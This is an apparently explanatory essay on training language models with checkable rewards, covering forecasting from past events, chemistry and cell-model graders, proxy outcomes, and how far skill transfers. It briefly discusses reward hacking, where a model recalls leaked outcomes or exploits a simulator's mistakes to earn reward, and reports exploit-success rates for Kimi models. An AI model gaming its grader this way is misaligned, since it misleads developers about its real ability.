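A developer doesn't have to wait if the event is over but the model hasn't been given the result. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 settled questions from Polymarket, a betting site where the price of a bet serves as a probability. For each question, they picked a date before it closed and gave a 14-billion-parameter model news headlines from before that date. They later added 100,000 questions that a language model had written from sources such as news articles.

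The researchers tested the model on 1,265 later questions and combined seven of its forecasts for each. Its Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.190, slightly better than the 0.202 scored by OpenAI's much larger o1. The market's score was still much better, at 0.151. In a simulation, betting one share on every question earned $52 using the model's forecasts and $39 using o1's, so the forecasts seem to have contained some information that the market lacked.

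Ordinary GRPO was poorly suited to this task because it divides each advantage by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and the model makes two forecasts, 0% and 10%. The 0% forecast scores better by 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and worse by 0.19 if it does, so 10% is the better forecast on average. But the division turns both differences into advantages of +1 and −1. The two outcomes then carry equal weight, and the update favours 0% nine times out of ten.

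This teaches a model to be overconfident. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. Without the division, 7.9% were, but the model sometimes switched to Chinese or wrote gibberish, so Turtel and colleagues penalized both.

A follow-up had a larger effect with far fewer questions. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 past events. A separate model, without access to the forecasts, used later news to determine what had happened. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the trained model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, compared with 0.211 for an untrained model seven times its size.

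Forecasting also makes unusually good use of each result. In the Thinking Machines recipe, the model makes 32 forecasts for every question, all graded against the same outcome. This works because the forecasts don't affect the event, whereas 32 different drugs or business decisions would each have to be tried to see their results.

Old news reports and records of what happened next were available long before anyone used them this way. For predicting public events, the wait for answers was therefore mostly a problem that someone could solve by building a data set, which fits the explanation that AI improves fastest where developers choose to work on it.

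### When the answer leaks

Training a model to predict past events can lead to a form of reward hacking. If the outcome is already in the model's training data, RL rewards the model for recalling it, which doesn't help it predict future events.

Sometimes a model can work out an answer just from knowing that the question has been settled. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine someone asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A test in 2025 that uses only settled questions can include this one only because she had died, since otherwise it would have stayed open until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one collection and 10% in another revealed their answers in much the same way.

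Search engines also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and allowed only pages from before 2020, the prominent results still included pages about American elections, although few people would have made that connection before the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Developers can reduce this problem by searching a fixed archive of old news, as *Curating the Future* does for its 8-billion-parameter forecaster.

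Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort a score badly. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that a leak that moves a forecast a fraction $w$ of the way towards the true outcome removes $w(2-w)$ of the squared error. For example, if a model without a leak gives an event a 60% chance and the event happens, its squared error is 0.16. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%, the error falls by 75%, to 0.04.

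The usual test for leaks is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie tried this on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after the data ended, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still seemed to have a leak, because models know more about the period just before their data ends and so forecast the following weeks better than later months. Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden jump in error at the date the data ends, or comparing the model with a similar one that can't have seen the answers.

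This makes some of the training results less certain. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes training an open model on about 10,000 past questions. Its score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly ahead of the best general models, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. But the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, while the test questions came from the second quarter of 2025. The model could have learned how some of the test events turned out from news attached to the later training questions.

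*Future-as-Label* is safer because all its test questions came after its training questions. The test questions start in February 2025 and the base model came out that April, so a few of the outcomes might have been in its pretraining data. But the model can't have learned many of them, because its score before training was hardly better than the score for always answering 50%.

### Have models caught up with the best human forecasters?

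Tests on events that haven't happened yet avoid most of these problems. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The institute had earlier projected parity for late 2026, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

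Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction sites, and forecasters can see the site's current probability before they answer. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what someone would score by copying it:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same runs, with the price | 68.1 |
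| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, July 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI, the leading system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown. Cassi AI and the superforecasters seem to have done better than the price, but neither result is statistically significant after correcting for the number of entries tested. The comparison between them also uses human results that are two years out of date. In the newer contest that Wilson reported, the ten best bots about matched the professionals as a team, but four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

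Training on outcomes probably explains only a little of this progress. According to Thinking Machines, the most successful systems in forecasting tournaments had combined careful research with general models that, as far as it knew, had not been trained to forecast. Outcome training can still help, as Mantic's trained model supplied two of the five forecasts in the best combination of models that Mantic found.

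### Experiments someone has already run

Chemistry laboratories have already recorded the results of a great many experiments. The research organisation FutureHouse used such records to train ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, describe 640,730 training problems with several kinds of grader:

| Grader | Typical problem | Approximate share |
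|---|---|---|
| Program | Propose a molecule with a given formula | 68% |
| Predictive model | Change a molecule to make it more soluble | 29% |
| Recorded measurement | Choose the molecule with a certain biological property | 2–3% |

Problems were scarcer where checking the answers takes more laboratory work. Almost 75,000 problems involved turning a molecule's name into its structure, which a program can check, but only 342 were about lethal doses.

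The questions about measured properties also had to be multiple choice, because nobody could grade a molecule that no laboratory had tested. Developers can use recorded data to train a model to recognise a good molecule among known ones, but not to reward it for inventing a better one.

After training, ether0 did best on open problems, where it had to produce its own answer, and it beat every general model in the comparison on them. On multiple choice it scored 50.1%, about the same as o1's 52.2%. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that it did better on the open problems partly because there were more of them, and partly because many had several acceptable answers, which made memorising less useful.

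On predicting the product of a reaction, ether0 reached 70% after about 46,000 examples. Molecular Transformer, a specialised program, got 64.1%, even though it had trained on nearly 480,000 reactions.

But Molecular Transformer was also one of ether0's graders. When ether0 had to propose a reaction that would make a certain molecule, it earned the reward if Molecular Transformer predicted that the reaction would produce that molecule. Since Molecular Transformer was wrong about a third of the time on one set of reactions, it probably rewarded some of ether0's proposals that wouldn't work, and only laboratory tests could show which ones.

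### What happens when the simulator is wrong?

Unlike recorded data, a predictive model can grade attempts that nobody has tested. In *rbio1*, Istrate, Milletari and colleagues at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative used a model of how cells behave to train a language model called rBio. The cell model graded rBio's answers without new experiments.

In training, rBio had to answer questions such as whether two genes are likely to be active together. Suppose the cell model estimates the chance at 80%, so "yes" gets a reward of 0.8 and "no" gets 0.2. If the true chance is 5%, the wrong answer gets the higher reward every time the question comes up.

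Biohub's *Reasoning with cells* acknowledges that such grades could produce an inaccurate model, and reports that rBio predicted how cells respond to changes better than several other language models did. This result is good evidence that the cell model was right often enough to be useful, but it doesn't show how many of the cell model's mistakes rBio learned.

Later projects rely more directly on experimental results. *OwkinZero* (2025) uses more than 300,000 questions about drug discovery with answers that a program can check. *PertMind* (2026) trains a language model on data about how cells respond when researchers disturb them, for example by switching off a gene. *CellRFT* (2026) uses biological test scores as the reward for models that predict these responses. But *PerturbCellRL* (2026) warns that a reward may reflect incomplete biological knowledge, and recommends independent experiments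 before anyone draws medical conclusions.

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of graders for robots, describes a partial remedy, which is to use several learned simulators and lower the reward where their predictions are uncertain. Suppose three simulators give one action scores of 9, 9 and 9, and another action scores of 15, 12 and 3. The second action has the higher average, at 10, but subtracting the standard deviation of about 5 lowers its score to about 5, while the first stays at 9. This penalty discourages the model from exploiting a mistake that only one simulator makes, but it doesn't help when all three make the same mistake.

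Testing the simulator thoroughly before training isn't enough. As *RSI-Anything* (2026) points out, once training has changed the model, it will propose different actions, so the developer has to test the simulator again on those. For a new drug or material, that means going back to the laboratory.

### Can robots run the experiments?

Automated laboratories can make experiments much faster. In 2020, a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool ran 688 experiments in eight days, while an algorithm used the results to choose what to try next. The experiments tested mixtures that help light split water, and the best were about six times as active as the initial ones.

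A language model can choose the experiments too. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 mixtures for an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks, and had cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. The laboratory tested thousands of mixtures at once, but the project had only six rounds. GPT-5's weights didn't change, so this was a search like AlphaEvolve's rather than RL.

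Training on this kind of feedback would be expensive but possible. If an experiment cost $10, grading as many attempts as R1-Zero made would cost about $53 million, which a leading developer could afford. A single robot producing one result every 17 minutes would need about 170 years, so the developer would buy hundreds.

More robots don't make a chemical reaction run or a cell grow any faster, though. R1-Zero's training had 10,400 steps, and if each step took a night to return its results, the run would take 28 years. A developer with slow experiments would need to learn more from each round, perhaps by training mostly in a simulator and correcting it with laboratory results.

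### Early signs of a distant result

When an outcome takes years, developers can reward an early sign of it instead. To grade Wei's diet of bison and broccoli, for example, a developer could measure people's cholesterol after 12 weeks rather than wait a decade or more for the outcome itself.

But an early sign can improve while the outcome gets worse. In the late 1980s, doctors in a large American trial gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. The drugs suppressed them, but patients who took the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those who took a placebo.

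RL would make such failures more likely. Cholesterol may predict heart disease fairly well among the diets that people already eat, but a model that has tried thousands of diets might find one that lowers cholesterol by making people ill. An early sign has to stay predictive for the unusual proposals that training produces, and checking this requires waiting for some of the final outcomes.

The same problem can arise in forecasting. A developer could grade a six-month forecast after a week by comparing it with the latest price on a prediction market. That would shorten the delay and make the grade depend less on luck, but it would train the model to predict the market price, including the market's mistakes. Han and colleagues object similarly to an earlier forecasting system that used a rubric to reward reasoning instead of the accuracy of the forecast.

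### Judging a decision that happens once

Suppose a strategy memo advises a company to raise its prices and predicts that 5% of customers will leave. Six months later, anyone with access to the sales figures can check the prediction. A developer could avoid the wait by collecting thousands of old memos and training a model on how their predictions turned out.

The advice is much harder to grade, because company records contain only the results of what the company did, not what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Perhaps profits rose by 4% after the price increase, but would have risen by 6% without it. The memo looks successful and RL would reinforce it, even though the company would have done better to ignore it.

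GRPO would also have no set of grades to compare. If a model writes eight memos with different advice, the company can follow only one, so the other seven never get a grade. Eight forecasts of one event, however, can all be graded once the outcome is known.

Companies can sometimes find the answer by experimenting. An online shop can offer eight prices to different groups of customers and find out which works best. But it can't test different ways of merging with a rival, because it can't repeat the merger.

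Luck is a problem even for simple predictions. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who commits to one outcome of an evenly balanced election and bases every other prediction on that guess. Suppose 100 questions all depend on who wins. A forecaster who answers 50% to each gets a Brier score of 0.25. One who gambles on the winner is equally likely to score 0, which is perfect, or 1, for an average of 0.5. A developer who trains on the one election that took place can't tell a lucky guess from good judgment, and the 100 questions provide little more evidence than one would.

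### What would more money change?

Much of the delay in getting answers comes from a shortage of laboratories or records, and developers can pay for both. Lightning Rod Labs describes training a model to predict events in patients' illnesses from their doctors' notes, using later entries in the same records as the answers. A hospital with 20 years of good records could grade a model's 20-year prognoses today if they were made from the oldest notes. A model can therefore learn from such records how even a very slow disease is likely to develop under existing treatments.

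A new treatment has no such records. If a disease takes 15 years to appear, confirming that a new drug prevents it takes about as long, unless researchers rely on an early sign that may be misleading.

Rare events can be hard to learn from even when the records are perfect. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 74% chance that a 30-year record contains none ($0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$). On a record with no disasters, a forecaster who said 0% every year would score better than one who correctly said 1%, so training would reward the worse forecaster.

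More data can solve this when there are many similar cases. If each of 1,000 dams has a 1% chance of failing every year, watching them for 30 years should reveal about 300 failures, which is plenty to learn from. But there is only one global financial system, so developers can't watch a thousand of them to learn how often they collapse.

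## Does skill gained on checkable tasks carry over to the rest?

Nobody can repeat a merger with different advice each time to find out which advice was best, but a model might still get better at advising on mergers by practising mathematics and code. How widely skill carries over determines whether models can improve in a field that has no grader of its own, or only once it has one.

Researchers can test whether skill carries over by training a model on one kind of task and measuring it on another. So far they have mostly used small models, which need less compute and so can be trained many times.

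### Five kinds of checkable work

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) starts with Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on 14 million examples. The researchers then trained five copies with RLVR, each on a different kind of task. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points:

| Trained on | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Coding (LiveCodeBench v6) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Following instructions (IFBench) | Using software tools (BFCL v3) |
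|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +19.1 | +2.6 | +15.8 | +1.7 | +0.3 |
| Coding | +3.9 | +6.9 | +3.9 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Science | +5.1 | +1.1 | +11.1 | +1.7 | −0.5 |
| Following instructions | +9.2 | +1.1 | +6.9 | +21.1 | +0.5 |
| Using software tools | +3.3 | +2.3 | +3.4 | +2.4 | +9.1 |

The copy trained on mathematics improved more at science questions than the copy trained on science. The researchers suggest this is because the science tests depend more on reasoning and calculation than on scientific knowledge. A developer would therefore have seen fast progress on these tests even without building a science grader.

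By contrast, only practice with tools improved tool use. None of the other training involved calling a tool or working over several turns, so the model had no chance to learn to do either.

But the other fields did seem to help once the model also practised with tools. A model trained on all five sets scored 60.7% on tool use, compared with 59.1% for the specialist. Tool tasks made up only about 12% of the mixture. If the training drew on each set in proportion to its size, the mixed model made less than a third as many attempts at tool tasks as the specialist. This fits Toner's guess that after broad training on checkable tasks, other fields will need only small sets of examples. However, all five fields have automatic checks, so the result doesn't show that the same would happen in a field without them.

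### A hundred kinds of puzzle

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, wrote more than 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on one category of puzzle and tested them on others:

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |
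| Games | Algebra | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| Logic | Graphs | 19.8% | 28.9% |
| Algebra | Games | 8.4% | 9.2% |
| Algebra | Grid puzzles (ARC) | 6.5% | 4.2% |

Training the model on games improved its algebra a lot, but training on algebra barely helped with games. One possible reason is that the model had seen plenty of algebra in pretraining and only needed to learn to use it, whereas it had little ability at the games for training to bring out. Some of the larger gains may also come from learning to give answers in a form the checking program can read.

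A second experiment supports this. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Llama model of similar size on mathematical puzzles, then tested them on MATH, a set of competition problems. The Qwen model improved by 9.7 points and the Llama model by 1.1. How much skill carries over therefore seems to depend on the model as well as on the training and test tasks, so it is risky to apply any of these figures to a leading model.

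### From mathematics to conversation

All of those tests have right answers. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether practice at mathematics also makes a model better at ordinary requests. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the grader. The prompts were either competition mathematics problems or everyday requests, and the grader was either a program that checked the answer or a reward model of the kind used in RLHF. For the last two columns, another model judged each answer against a reference model's answer.

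| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Requests (AlpacaEval) | Harder requests (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, program | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Requests, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on checkable mathematics produced 45% as much improvement on AlpacaEval as direct practice did, and 71% as much on Arena-Hard. That is a lot of spillover, but it seems to level off. An earlier model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. With direct practice, the score rose from 34.8 with 1,000 prompts to 61.2 with all 5,000, and was still climbing steeply at that point.

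The starting model probably exaggerates the spillover. Qwen3-4B-Base had no training as an assistant, so almost any RL might teach it to stick to the question and finish its answer. HumanEval scores rose by about 20 to 26 points whatever the copies were trained on. A leading developer's model has already learned those basics, so more training on mathematics would presumably add less.

Training on everyday requests also improved mathematics. The copy trained this way never saw an answer key, but it did about as well on MATH500 as the copy trained on checked mathematics. Checking answers helped more on AIME problems, where the copy trained on checked mathematics scored 14.3% and the other copy scored 11.7%. So most of the gain in mathematics didn't require checking answers directly, at least in short runs with a small model that couldn't reason at length. The leading models' results in mathematics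 come from much longer training, in which a reward model might be less reliable.

Yin and colleagues also tried training on mathematics first and everyday requests second. This scored about the same on Arena-Hard as training on everyday requests alone, and lower on AlpacaEval, at 48.8. Starting with mathematics therefore didn't make the later training more effective. But they used all 5,000 requests in the second stage, whereas Toner's guess is about whether a few hundred or a few thousand examples would be enough after much heavier training.

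### Habits, knowledge and taste

The skills that carry over seem to be mostly general habits. Toner's examples are noticing a mistake and backtracking to try again, and breaking a problem into parts and combining the solutions. Coding practice may also teach a model to read the instructions first and test its work before finishing, which is useful in almost any job.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared two ways of training a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning (RL) mainly changed how readily the model used logical words such as "but" and "so". Training it to imitate another model's worked solutions to the same problems also changed its use of many words irrelevant to the task. Imitation damaged other abilities too. Training on long worked solutions lowered the average score on four tests that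 need little reasoning from 45.7 to 21.1, while RL raised it to 53.2.

Gains carry over less to tasks that depend on knowledge, because solving equations doesn't teach a model the side effects of a drug. In the same experiment, RL on mathematics raised the score on GPQA-Diamond by 15.1 points but on healthcare exam questions by only 2.6. In *MARO* (2026), training models on social interaction with one another raised scores in mathematics and instruction following by about 2.5 to 3.3 points but had only a modest effect on tests of knowledge.

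Even the habits a model learns on checkable tasks don't always help elsewhere. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), ordinary RL lowered a model's score from 25.7% to 23.5% on a test of deciding, from a story, how to assign people to teams. *To Mix or To Merge* also reports that training on all five fields at once badly weakened the model's ability to check the steps of its own work, while practice using tools over several turns strengthened it.

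There is hardly any good evidence about taste. Greenblatt's agents chose research ideas badly even when they could measure every result, which suggests that coding practice hadn't taught them to recognize promising ideas. Yin and colleagues' experiment is probably the closest to a controlled test. In it, models improved most at giving answers people would prefer when the grader rewarded those answers. But choosing between two chatbot replies is very different from knowing which experiment to run next.

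### Removing the hacking practice

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish. During development, Moonshot found that the model was getting steadily better at hacking as training continued. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in the RL mixture.

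Anyone can modify a model once its weights are public, so Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then compared the resulting model with one trained on the uncut material. In the test, an agent receives a program, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It succeeds if it exploits the flaw to run code of its choice within three attempts.

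The version with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. Their predecessor solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The full training therefore added 57.2 points, and the released version kept 47.7 of them, or 83%. But the cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which matters to someone relying on the model to break into a system.

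This suggests that a developer can get most of a specialised skill from general training in a neighbouring field. The specialised data added 9.5 points once everything else was in place, which gives a rough measure of its value.

However, hacking is a kind of programming, and a computer can check whether an exploit works. The comparison tests transfer between two closely related, checkable skills, so it provides little evidence about transfer to law or fiction. It also doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because Moonshot made cuts at both stages and published only their combined effect.

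The released model had also learned about security before the cuts. According to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the existing K3 model without repeating the pretraining. K3.1 Pro therefore kept whatever K3 had learned about software flaws, and general coding training may have taught it to use that knowledge. A model pretrained without any text about hacking might have learned much less.

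The predecessor's low score also needs explaining. British and American government evaluators tested K3 on harder exploits in Chrome's JavaScript engine. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 never managed to run code of its choice in 41 tasks, whereas the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the reason may be distillation, which is training partly on the answers of other companies' models. Those models block many questions about hacking, so K3 could have been good at programming but unusually weak at hacking. Part of the rise from 33% to 81% would then come from filling that gap in a model that could already program well, which is probably easier than teaching it a new skill.

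### How much spillover do people expect?

Toner's guess covers a wide range. At the optimistic end, a developer might need one small set of examples for a job as broad as being a personal assistant. At the other end, it might need separate sets for booking a flight, scheduling a meeting and summarising the day. Developers would then have to build graders or examples for thousands of tasks, which is much closer to a situation where each field improves only once it has its own. Toner adds that many machine learning researchers expect training on checkable tasks, and its spillover to other tasks, to advance AI very far, while less technical people tend to be more sceptical.

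Some sceptics who follow the research closely put the spillover to unchecked tasks below 10%, so training that makes a model 50% better at checked tasks would make it less than 5% better at the rest. A more hopeful guess is that a model needs three to ten times as much practice on a checkable task to get the same benefit as from practising a closely related unchecked one. At that rate, practising the checkable task would save money on grading wherever automatic grading costs less than a tenth as much as expert grading.

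Huan and colleagues' results show how slippery such percentages are. They define a transferability index as

$$\text{TI} = \frac{\text{average relative gain on other tests}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}} \times 100\%$$

For the RL model, the index was 29% on the four tests that need little reasoning. Most of that came from one test of answering questions in a conversation, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, a relative gain of 182%. Without that test, the index falls to about 5%. If gains are measured in points rather than as percentages, the remaining three tests improved by an average of 4.0 and mathematics by 26.2, so the index is 15%.

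So the scores from one training run can support a spillover of 29%, 15% or 5%, and people who accept them all can still disagree about whether it was above 10%. These tests also have known answers, so none of the three figures directly measures the unchecked work that the sceptics have in mind.

### Why outsiders can't settle it

To measure spillover, researchers have to know which tasks a model was trained on, and the leading developers keep that secret. When a new model writes better legal memos, outsiders can't tell whether the improvement carried over from mathematics or whether the developer bought 500 legal tasks with rubrics and trained the model on them.

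Toner discusses Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI disclosed that it trained the model with RL on browsing tasks made for the purpose, but it didn't disclose how many automatically graded tasks it used. Deep Research would be an example of a new grader if there were a great many, and of spillover if there was only a small set on top of a model that had already learned to reason by training on mathematics and code.

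A denial that a model was trained on a particular task leaves open whether it was trained on similar ones. A notice on the livestream where Claude plays Pokémon says that Claude was not trained on any Pokémon games, but it doesn't exclude training on other video games, which could teach much the same skills.

Secrecy about training tasks also makes it hard to test whether skill carries over. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes RL across "hundreds of downstream domains" and gains in all of them, but doesn't list them. Outsiders would need to test the model on tasks it wasn't trained on, and they can't tell which tasks those are.

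Experiments on small open models avoid this problem because researchers can choose every task. But they can't show whether a model hundreds of times larger, with far more knowledge, would carry over more of what it learns to other tasks.

A developer could produce better evidence by repeating Moonshot's comparison with legal tasks and having lawyers compare the results. Maier suggests asking other developers to publish comparisons like Moonshot's. They have a commercial reason to refuse, since competitors would learn from the results which graders are worth buying.
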